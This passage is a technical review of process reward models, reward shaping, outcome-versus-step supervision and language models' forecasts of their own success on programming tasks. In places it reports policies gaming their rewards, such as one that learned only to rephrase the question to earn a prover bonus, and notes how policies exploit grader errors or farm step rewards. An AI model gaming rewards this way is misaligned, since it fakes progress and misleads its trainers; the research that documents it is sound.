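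Wang and colleagues saw the effect of recoveries when they labelled 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time. With more continuations, the hard labels agreed less often, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Choosing between hard and soft labels made little difference to the finished grader, so they used hard labels, which were simpler to train on, with eight continuations per step. A simpler automatic method, checking whether the numbers in a step match those in a reference solution, agreed with the human labels 75% of the time.

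Math-Shepherd then used the grader to train Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. For LLaMA2-7B, accuracy with step rewards was 2.4 points higher than with the outcome reward model on GSM8K and 0.8 points higher on MATH. But the outcome reward model was itself a learned grader that estimated whether the answer was right, so the experiment does not show how step rewards compare with checking the answer directly.

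The grader also became less useful as the policy improved. Before the reinforcement learning, using the grader to choose among 256 Mistral-7B solutions to each MATH problem scored 2.2 points higher than a majority vote. Afterwards, it scored 1.2 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

### Searching for the first mistake

Labelling every step of an *M*-step solution takes *N* × *M* continuations, at *N* per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs far fewer because it looks only for the first mistake in a wrong solution. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any succeed, it assumes that the first half is correct and searches the second half. If none do, it searches the first half.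 It repeats this on the remaining half until a single step is left.

In a solution with 16 steps, this takes 4 checks, so at 8 continuations per check it needs 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to check every step. The method also keeps the continuations in a tree and then searches some of them for mistakes. It favours those that started from a promising prefix but still ended in a wrong answer, much as Lightman and colleagues chose "convincing" wrong solutions for their labellers.

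Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels in this way. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the resulting grader weighted the votes among many sampled solutions. Some of that gain would have come from voting alone, and none came from training the policy. The search shares the weakness of hard labels, because it treats a prefix as correct if even one continuation succeeds. If the completer recovers from the first mistake, the search moves on and labels a later step as the first mistake instead.

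### Whose chance of success?

The progress of +0.5 depends on which model continued the attempt. A strong model might solve the counting problem 8 times out of 8 both before and after the policy works out the overlap, and a very weak one might solve it 0 times out of 8 both times. Either would give the step no credit. As Zhang shows, a different continuation policy defines a different quantity, so these grades are not noisy estimates of one true value. A grade means little unless the researcher states which policy it refers to.

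*ProcessBench* points out that labels from one model's continuations may therefore not fit another model's solutions. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and that it helped if the completer had already trained on the questions. That might suggest using the strongest completer available.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reached a different conclusion because they had a different purpose. They wanted rewards that would help a policy find right answers, and argue that correctness is the wrong target for this. A policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution. They therefore reward progress, and measure it with a separate policy μ that they call the *prover*. The credit for a step is

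$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here *Q* is the chance that π, the policy being trained, will succeed after the step, and the outcome rewards supply this term. *A* is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and it counts as a bonus with weight α. A step that raises the prover's chance of success earns the bonus even if the attempt later fails.

The policy is not a useful prover for itself in reinforcement learning, because adding its own progress to the outcome rewards gives the same training update as the outcome rewards alone. Most steps also show no progress under a very weak prover, which fails from nearly every prefix, or a very strong one, which succeeds from nearly every prefix. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The policy learned to only rephrase the question, since the prover could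 still solve the problem after any rephrasing.

One way to get a suitable prover is to let the original policy make *K* attempts and keep a correct one, if any. If a single attempt succeeds with chance *p*, this "best-of-*K*" prover succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The table shows a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20.

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
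|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | +0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover makes the step stand out most clearly. According to Setlur and colleagues' theoretical analysis, a good prover's progress values differ widely among the steps the policy might take and do not contradict the policy's own values too strongly. The prover does not have to be better than the policy.

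*Process advantage verifiers* are graders trained on sampled continuations to predict the prover's progress. When few continuations were available, it was better to spread them over many prefixes; with more, it was better to sample repeatedly from each prefix to reduce noise. In tests on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, a search that used the verifiers to decide which partial solutions to extend was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Best-of-4 provers did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32, and a 9B prover helped the 27B policy more than a 27B prover did.

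In reinforcement learning, the verifiers raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone for both the 2B and the 9B policy, much more than the 1–2% gains that Setlur and colleagues cite for earlier automatic step rewards. Training also reached the same accuracy about six times faster, measured in policy training iterations. This measure excludes the continuations needed to train the verifier beforehand. A 2B prover gave the best results for both policies, even though both overtook it within a few updates.

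### Step rewards from a pair of language models

A grader that learns before the policy's training starts will go out of date, as Math-Shepherd's did. Updating it with new continuations throughout training would take a lot of computation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid the continuations altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses two copies of the language model that the policy starts from. One copy, the reference, stays fixed, and the other becomes the grader. The reward for token *t* is

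$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability the grader gives the token after the preceding text, and the denominator is the reference's probability for the same token. PRIME sets β to 0.05. If the grader gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.10, the reward is 0.05 × log 3, or about +0.055. If the grader instead gives it 0.02, the reward is about −0.080.

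The grader's score for an attempt is the sum of these rewards. A standard function turns that score into a probability, which training moves towards 1 if the final answer was right and towards 0 if it was wrong, so training requires no step labels. To give successful attempts high scores, the grader has to assign their tokens higher probabilities than the reference does, and each term of the sum can then serve as a reward for its token.

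In each round, the policy makes four attempts at each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The trainer computes the token rewards, then updates the grader on the same attempts and outcomes. For each attempt, the trainer subtracts the average of the other attempts from both the implicit rewards and the outcome reward. A token's credit combines the adjusted outcome reward with the adjusted implicit rewards from that token onwards. In the first round the two copies are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the policy learns only from outcomes. Later updates keep the grader current as the policy changes, which should make the grader's mistakes harder to exploit.

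With a 7B model trained on mathematics and code, PRIME needed 40% as many samples as outcome-only training to reach the same training reward, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. After 240 updates, average accuracy on seven tests had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with outcomes alone. PRIME led by 5 points on 500 MATH problems, but the two methods tied on the 2024 AIME. Updating the grader during the run worked better than training it beforehand on extra attempts and then keeping it fixed. Cui and colleagues also found that the implicit scores worked better as rewards than as a value function.

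The log-ratio comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which reports that adding step-level data did not improve the choice among finished solutions. This may mean that the outcomes already contained the information, or that a grader of this form cannot use step labels. Some evidence suggests that the form itself is limited. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained graders of several sizes on pairs of responses in which one was preferable. Implicit graders were 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary ones at picking the better of two finished responses, and larger models did not close the gap.

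### A forecast at every token

An ordinary reward model learns from its score at the last token of a response. It also produces a number at every earlier token, but nothing in its training gives those numbers a meaning. Nikulkov's method, *temporally coherent reward modeling* (TCRM), makes each one a forecast of the final score. It adds two penalties to the usual training:

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

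Here *r* with index *k* is the score after token *k*, and *K* is now the last token. In each bracket, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. The left-hand penalty works like learning from the final result, and the right-hand one works like temporal-difference learning. Both pull each score towards the average of its target, but the final target is the reward model's own score after the last token, not a real outcome.

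To test the forecasts, Nikulkov checked whether the better of two responses already had the higher score halfway through. With a 32B model, TCRM's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary reward model. With a 1.7B model, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on finished responses hardly changed. In one example, a model had to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8. The TCRM score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered because the later numbers were correct.

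Because the same model now produces both a final reward and a forecast at every token, PPO can also use it as the critic. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per update by 19%, and the trained policy was equally good. Nikulkov notes that such a score reflects the expected result after someone continues the response, not the quality of the text so far.

### Blaming the weakest step

Methods that derive step grades from outcomes differ in how they divide the blame for a wrong answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that implicit rewards are summed over the steps, so every step shares the blame whether or not it caused the failure. When grades come from sampled continuations, a step's grade depends on what happens after it. The paper instead starts from the rule that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is correct.

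Their grader, LCA, estimates for each prefix the probability *p* that it already contains a mistake. It combines these into one estimate for the whole solution, which training compares with the final answer:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The weights *w* are larger for prefixes with a higher estimated chance of a mistake, and a smaller α increases the difference between the weights. Suppose the estimates for the five prefixes of a solution are 0.05, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because the third step is wrong. A plain average gives 0.56, which understates the chance that the solution is wrong. The weighted sum gives 0.71 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2.

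Taking the highest estimate would follow the rule most directly, but it failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the grader could learn to judge only that one and give all the others the same meaningless value. The weighted sum prevents this by giving every prefix some weight.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a related method that applies the same principle when a policy trains on step grades. PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the lowest grade in the attempt, and gives the later steps nothing. Adding the grades together instead would also add up the grader's errors, which a policy can exploit by writing many steps that get undeservedly high scores.

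LCA still assumes that a right answer means every step was right, which is often false on hard problems. In one test, Jia and colleagues removed this source of error by using human labels to tell the grader whether each solution contained a mistake, but not where. With α = 0.2, the grader found first mistakes nearly as well as one trained on every step label. This suggests that the false assumption about right answers is a bigger obstacle than locating the mistake.

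### How well do graders find the first mistake?

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to problems that range from school to olympiad level. For each solution, a grader has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one. A grader that never reports a mistake therefore gets an F1 of 0, even though it is right about every correct solution.

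The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and could see a reference solution, but on the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the solutions with a mistake. The researchers dropped about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed, which probably makes the benchmark easier than the original collection.

The table combines results from *ProcessBench*, Nikulkov, and Jia and colleagues.

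| Grader | What it learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations | 31.5 |
| LCA, 7B | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Implicit process reward, 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | No special training as a grader | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 |
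| o1-mini, prompted | No special training as a grader | 87.9 |

The graders that learned from final answers had different training data and underlying models, so their scores in the table can't be used to rank their methods. When Jia and colleagues trained several methods on the same solutions and the same 7B model, LCA scored 40.2, implicit rewards 32.5, OmegaPRM 30.8 and Math-Shepherd 27.8. They had chosen α using one of the benchmark's four parts, which gives LCA a slight advantage.

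All the graders without step labels do badly on hard problems. TCRM's score falls from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on the hardest set, while o1-mini's falls only from 93.2 to 82.4. Asking a strong reasoning model to check the solution is therefore the most successful way to find mistakes without collecting step labels. The model can work through the mathematics before it answers, which takes much more computation than a single pass by a PRM. The o1-mini result is from December 2024, and the best current reasoning models would probably score higher.

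The benchmark scores graders on how well they recognise correct steps, so a grader that perfectly forecasts success could still do poorly on it. This mismatch explains part of Math-Shepherd's low score.

A PRM's scores can also be poor estimates of the chance of success. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) found this for the PRM that accompanies Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose scores became less reliable later in a solution. Using these scores to search through partial solutions was not significantly better than choosing among finished ones, but the test had only 23 problems and could easily have missed a small improvement.

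*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a grader by its effect on the policy that learns from it. Graders' scores for finding mistakes do not predict that effect well. Implicit graders score between 31 and 43 on *ProcessBench*, which tests how well they find mistakes, yet PRIME's policy learned faster with implicit rewards than from outcomes alone. Setlur and colleagues' 9B policy learned most from the progress of a 2B prover that was worse at mathematics than the policy.

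## Is intermediate feedback necessary, or does it only make learning faster?

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever recommended value functions but conceded that anything a trainer can do with one, "you can do without, just more slowly". How much this concedes depends on the size of the slowdown. A model can still be trained if training takes twice as long, but not if it takes a billion times as long. It also depends on where the feedback comes from, because a value function learns from outcomes, while a person who marks the steps of a solution may know things that the outcomes don't contain.

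### Riding in circles

Trainers often add small rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can change what the learner learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

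*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a version small enough to check by hand. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and the last step, into the goal, adds 100. To encourage the learner, the trainer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now adds 2 and a step back still subtracts 1, so going forward and back adds 1. The learner can always increase its total by doing this once more before it finishes, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

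Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The trainer chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), which can be any function that gives a number to each state. For moving from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner gets an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount. Any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and the reverse is true as well.

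The proof is short when there is no discount (γ = 1) and every attempt ends. If an attempt passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, its extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the extra rewards are added up, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the trainer sets the potential of every finished attempt to 0, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends on the starting point but not on the policy. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's score by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

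In Klassen's example, the trainer can let the potential rise by 3 with each position. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, because the bicycle loses the potential it had gained. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as two steps without shaping.

If the potential isn't set to 0 when an attempt finishes, training can favour a worse style of solution. Suppose the potential is a grader's score for the text so far, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. One style is right 60% of the time and finishes with an average score of 0.5. Another is right only 40% of the time but sounds more convincing and finishes with an average score of 0.9. Adding the average reward and final score gives 1.1 for the first style and 1.3 for the second. The same starting potential is subtracted from both, so training favours the second.

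Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the trainer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also harmless. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. In two small grid games, putting the bonuses into potential form kept the learner from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

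A language model cannot return to an earlier prefix, because its text only gets longer. Each prefix also has just one history, so the running total of the step rewards up to that point is a potential. Any step reward therefore fits the rule until the end of the attempt, where the totals can differ between attempts. If a trainer gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct step, a model can correctly restate the question ten times and collect 1.0, as much as it would get for the right answer. The trainer could fix this by subtracting the running total at the end. But GRPO gives every token the total for the attempt, so the subtraction would leave it with only the outcome reward. The corrected step rewards can help only a learner that credits each step with the rewards that follow it.

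### What makes a good potential

If any potential is safe, the trainer can look for the one that makes learning easiest. Shaping lowers each state's value by that state's potential. So if the potential equals V\*, the value of each state under the best possible policy, all the new values are 0. When each action has a single definite result, the best action in any state then earns an immediate reward of 0, and every worse action earns less. The learner can therefore identify the best action from the next reward alone.

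V\* is unknown before training, but a rough guess can help. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Each step cost 1, and a move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square ten steps away. Learning was faster with this potential, or with one half as large, than with none. In another test, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential went up with each flag.

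But V\* can be a poor choice for language models because it assumes perfect play from that point on. In the counting problem, a perfect solver at 280 would notice the double subtraction and correct it. The value under perfect play is therefore 1 both before and after the mistake, so the shaping reward doesn't penalize the mistake. Setlur and colleagues ran into the same problem with very strong provers. A learner that would get stuck at 280 needs a potential that falls there, such as its own current chance of success. The shaping reward for a step is then the progress that step makes.

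### Working out step rewards from totals

The shaping theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long a learner takes to find it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared how many attempts a learner needs when it sees the reward for each step with how many it needs when it sees only the total. In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of attempts by an earlier policy, each *H* steps long.

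A learner that is given only the total reward for each attempt can try to estimate the reward for each step. It fits a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in every attempt add up, as nearly as possible, to the observed total. It can then use these estimates with any method designed for step rewards.

The danger is that errors may cancel. If two steps are really worth 0.5 each, a rule that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 still gets the total right. But if a new policy follows the overrated step with a different one, nothing cancels the error of 0.3.

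Whether this happens depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the old attempts represent what a new policy would do:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\text{old}}(s_h, a_h)}$$

Here *d* is how often a policy reaches state *s* at step *h* and takes action *a* there. If the new policy does this in 50% of its attempts and the old policy did it in 5%, the ratio is 10. *C* is the largest such ratio, and it is infinite if the new policy does something the old one never did.

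One could also compare how often the two policies produce a whole attempt, and researchers had generally expected learning from outcomes to depend on that comparison. The resulting ratio can be much larger than *C*. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps, the old policy chose between two actions at random at each step, and the new policy always takes the same one. If the state is just the number of steps taken, *C* is 2. But the old policy had only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of producing the new policy's attempt, so the ratio for whole attempts is 2²⁰, or about a million.

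Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the smaller number is enough. Their argument looks at attempts that pass through the same state by different routes. If the state contains everything that affects what happens next, the route into it and the route out of it are independent, so the errors in the estimated rewards satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{before} + \text{after} \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{before} \mid s) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{after} \mid s)$$

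The estimated totals are nearly right, so the left side is small for any state that the old policy visited often. Both parts on the right must then be small too, unless their errors cancel. Errors can cancel only if they are about the same on every route, such as +0.3 on every way into the state and −0.3 on every way out, and in that case they also cancel for the new policy.

States where the errors vary a lot must be rare in the old attempts, and the new policy visits them at most *C* times as often. By applying this argument at each step in turn, they showed that the estimated score of any policy differs from its true score by at most about

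$$H^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward rules, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many attempts halve the error. Learning from outcomes is thus no harder statistically than learning from steps, apart from factors that are polynomial in *H*. Such factors grow like *H*² or *H*³, which is far slower than 2 to the power *H*.

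### Advantages are safe, but success rates are not

The same paper examines the step rewards that trainers compute from sampled continuations. If the learner's reward at each step is the advantage of its action under any fixed policy μ (mu), its expected total reward is its own expected outcome minus μ's. Because μ's expected outcome does not depend on the learner, the policy with the highest expected total reward also has the best expected outcome. This is potential-based shaping again, with μ's value function as the potential. It works even if μ is a bad policy, though the learner learns little from a very weak one.

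A small counterexample in the paper shows that the Q-function of a policy μ, which adds up the rewards expected from following μ after each step, can mislead the learner. The learner first moves to b or c, for no reward. Its next action earns 1 or 0 at b, and 2/3 or 1/2 at c. Because μ takes the worse action in both places, its expected reward is 0 after moving to b and 1/2 after moving to c, so the Q-function is higher for c even though the learner could earn more at b.

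| Learner's route | True reward | Sum of μ's Q-values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To b, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To c, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that adds up Q-values goes to c and gets a third less reward than it could have, because it counts the good prospects at c twice, once on arrival and again when it collects the reward. Math-Shepherd's step rewards are similar to Q-values, since they estimate the chance of success after each step. Its policies improved anyway, so this double counting is not always harmful.

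### What the guarantee leaves out

Polynomial factors can be large. When Jia, Rakhlin and Xie adapted an existing method to learn from total rewards, its guarantee for a solution of *H* steps required *H*³ times as many attempts as the original did with step rewards. That is 1,000 times as many for ten steps and a million times as many for 100. These figures compare what can be proved, and a real learner may need far fewer attempts, but they don't show that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable.

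The argument also relies on different attempts passing through the same state. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state again. The final state contains the whole attempt, so coverage of states becomes coverage of whole attempts, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem still holds, but *C* can be so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing for either kind of supervision.

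The step rewards in the theorem are parts of the outcome, but a person's judgement that a step is wrong can add information that the outcome lacks. For example, the outcome of the solution that reached 320 by a false rule does not reveal the mistake, although outcomes on other problems might eventually expose the rule. Because the theorem compares two ways of reporting the same reward, it does not show whether human step labels are worth collecting.

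Finally, the theorem is about the number of attempts a learner needs, not the amount of computation. It assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting rule among all the candidates, while trainers adjust a large network a little at a time and may not reach that rule. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie infer that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties". They may be right, but step feedback is still useful if it makes up for a weakness in the algorithms trainers have now, until that weakness is fixed.

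### When no attempt succeeds

Coverage fails completely if the policy never does what success requires. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, and the policy gets each one right half the time. On average, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and every attempt before the first success gets an outcome of 0. If someone checks each step and lets the policy retry from the last correct one, it finishes the task after an average of 20 tries at single steps. With 30 steps, the policy needs an average of about a billion whole attempts without these checks, or 60 tries at single steps with them.

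A critic would not help here at the start, because after a thousand failures and no successes it would predict 0 everywhere. Useful feedback has to come from a source that can identify a good step without having seen this policy succeed, such as a person, a set of rules, or a grader trained on easier problems.

A learner that makes its own attempts can look for better data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and replaces *C* with *coverability*, the best coverage that any single dataset could give for all the policies under consideration. If coverability is small, the paper's method learns from outcomes with only about *H* times as many attempts as a well-known method needs with step rewards.

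However, a learner can manage without step rewards and still rely on a value function. For environments like text, where each action has one definite result, the simpler version of their method learns a value function from the outcomes. It adjusts the function until the changes in value from one step to the next add up to the observed outcome. Learning a reward rule first and then exploring with it can fail altogether, because a mistaken rule may keep the learner away from the evidence against it.

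Chen and colleagues also constructed a family of two-step tasks in which learning from outcomes alone can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards. The rewards in these tasks depend on *d* unknown numbers. With step rewards, about *d*²/ε² attempts are enough to come within ε of the best possible score. With outcomes alone, the number of attempts grows exponentially with *d*, even to come within 0.1 of the best score.

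They prove this by showing that the outcome-only problem is as hard as a known search problem, where the reward stays flat until the learner's choice is close to a hidden direction. To see how step rewards could help, suppose the first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to the hidden direction, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount unless the choice is very close. A learner given the first reward separately can follow it towards the hidden direction, but one given only the sum has to guess. In 100 dimensions, a random guess comes within 60 degrees of the hidden direction less than once in ten million tries.

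Such tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that mathematics or programming problems resemble them. But the tasks are counterexamples to the general claim that intermediate feedback can save only a modest amount of time.

### How many bits are in a grade?

Long before a task becomes impossible, outcome rewards may carry very little information. Sutskever told Patel that reinforcement learning consumes so much compute partly because long attempts give "a relatively small amount of learning per rollout". Information theory puts a limit on that amount. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its grade carries on average

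$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits (*H* now stands for entropy, not the number of steps).

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

If 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, the trainer gets about 8 bits of information from 100 attempts. Each failure carries only 0.014 bits because failure is expected, while a rare success carries 6.6 bits. GRPO with groups of eight would get no signal from 92% of its groups. If the attempts were as long as DeepSeek-R1's on the AIME, the trainer would have only those 8 bits for training on 2.3 million tokens.

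Step labels can carry much more information than a final grade. Suppose ten-step solutions fail 99 times in 100, and the first mistake is equally likely at any step. Marking the first mistake then gives 0.08 + 0.99 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.4 bits, about 40 times the 0.08 bits from the final grade alone.

These figures are upper limits on what the learner could find out, and much of the information in a label may be useless. A grader that labels every step at random produces ten bits per solution but teaches the learner nothing. A learner can also fail to use good information. The trainer can get more bits without grading any steps by choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time, if such problems are available.

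The limit also applies to a critic. A critic that learns only from the final grades cannot contain more information about the task than those grades and the information already in the network. But it can make better use of the grades by applying what it learned from one attempt to similar prefixes in others. Sutskever's concession is most convincing for this kind of value function, because a slower method could learn from the same outcomes.

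## Can language models tell how well they are doing partway through a task?

A critic has to learn from outcomes which partial attempts are promising. A language model has already learned much about mathematics and programming from its training text, so a trainer might get a forecast more easily by asking the model how likely it is to succeed. Its answer could also contain information that the outcomes lack. In the experiments so far, however, models without special training greatly overestimated how often they would succeed, and their forecasts midway through long programming tasks poorly predicted which attempts would fail. Training improves the forecasts, mainly by teaching the model which tasks are too hard for it.

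### Two ways for a forecast to be good

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied an early version of this question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. P(IK) suits questions that test recall, such as what the capital of France is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extend it to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", for tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program.

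Forecasts like these can be good in two ways. They can be *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the model succeeds, and they can rank successes above failures, which AUROC measures. Suppose a model solves 27 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a 27% chance, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because the forecasts don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from the ones it will fail. If it gives 95% to every task it will solve and 90% to every task it will fail, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it overestimates its chances by an average of 64 percentage points.

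Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. Anyone with a record of past results could learn that this model fails when it forecasts a 90% chance of success and succeeds when it forecasts 95%. But rescaling the forecasts cannot change the AUROC if they stay in the same order.

Ranking also matters more than calibration for credit assignment. Suppose a forecast is always 20 points too high. The error cancels when the trainer subtracts the forecast before a step from the forecast after it, so only the last step, which ends in a real outcome, gets the wrong credit. But if the forecasts are no higher for good prefixes than for bad ones, subtracting them produces only noise.

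### One hundred programming tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. On average, a task requires changing 107 lines of code across four files, and an attempt can take about 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks.

A second copy of the same model made the forecasts. It could read the project's files but not change them or run the tests. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the record of the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes). This is close to self-assessment, although the copy reviewed the work instead of doing it.

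| Model and true success rate | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Average forecast | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Average forecast | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Average forecast | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |
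| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident about finished patches, predicting success rates of 73%, 77% and 61% when the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. They became less confident as they worked, with confidence falling in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Opus 4.5's. But it fell by about as much in the successes as in the failures, and the average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. For Opus 4.5, the fall was slightly larger in the successes, at 46 points compared with 38. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet".

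Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17% during the work, then rose to 61% for the finished patches, although these were the same 100 tasks with the same 27 successes. A well-calibrated forecaster's average would have stayed at 27%, with its forecasts rising for the tasks it was going to solve and falling for the others. Opus 4.5's forecasts seem to have depended more on the stage of the attempt than on the quality of the work.

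The AUROC figures are too uncertain to show whether any model got better or worse at ranking the tasks, because the 95% intervals for the forecasts before and after the work are about 0.25 wide. The midway figures come from the same 100 tasks, so even the best of them, Gemini's 0.64, may be little better than guessing. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after seeing the patch, but with so few tasks this is only suggestive.

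A finished patch could mislead the forecaster. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the solver might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

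### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

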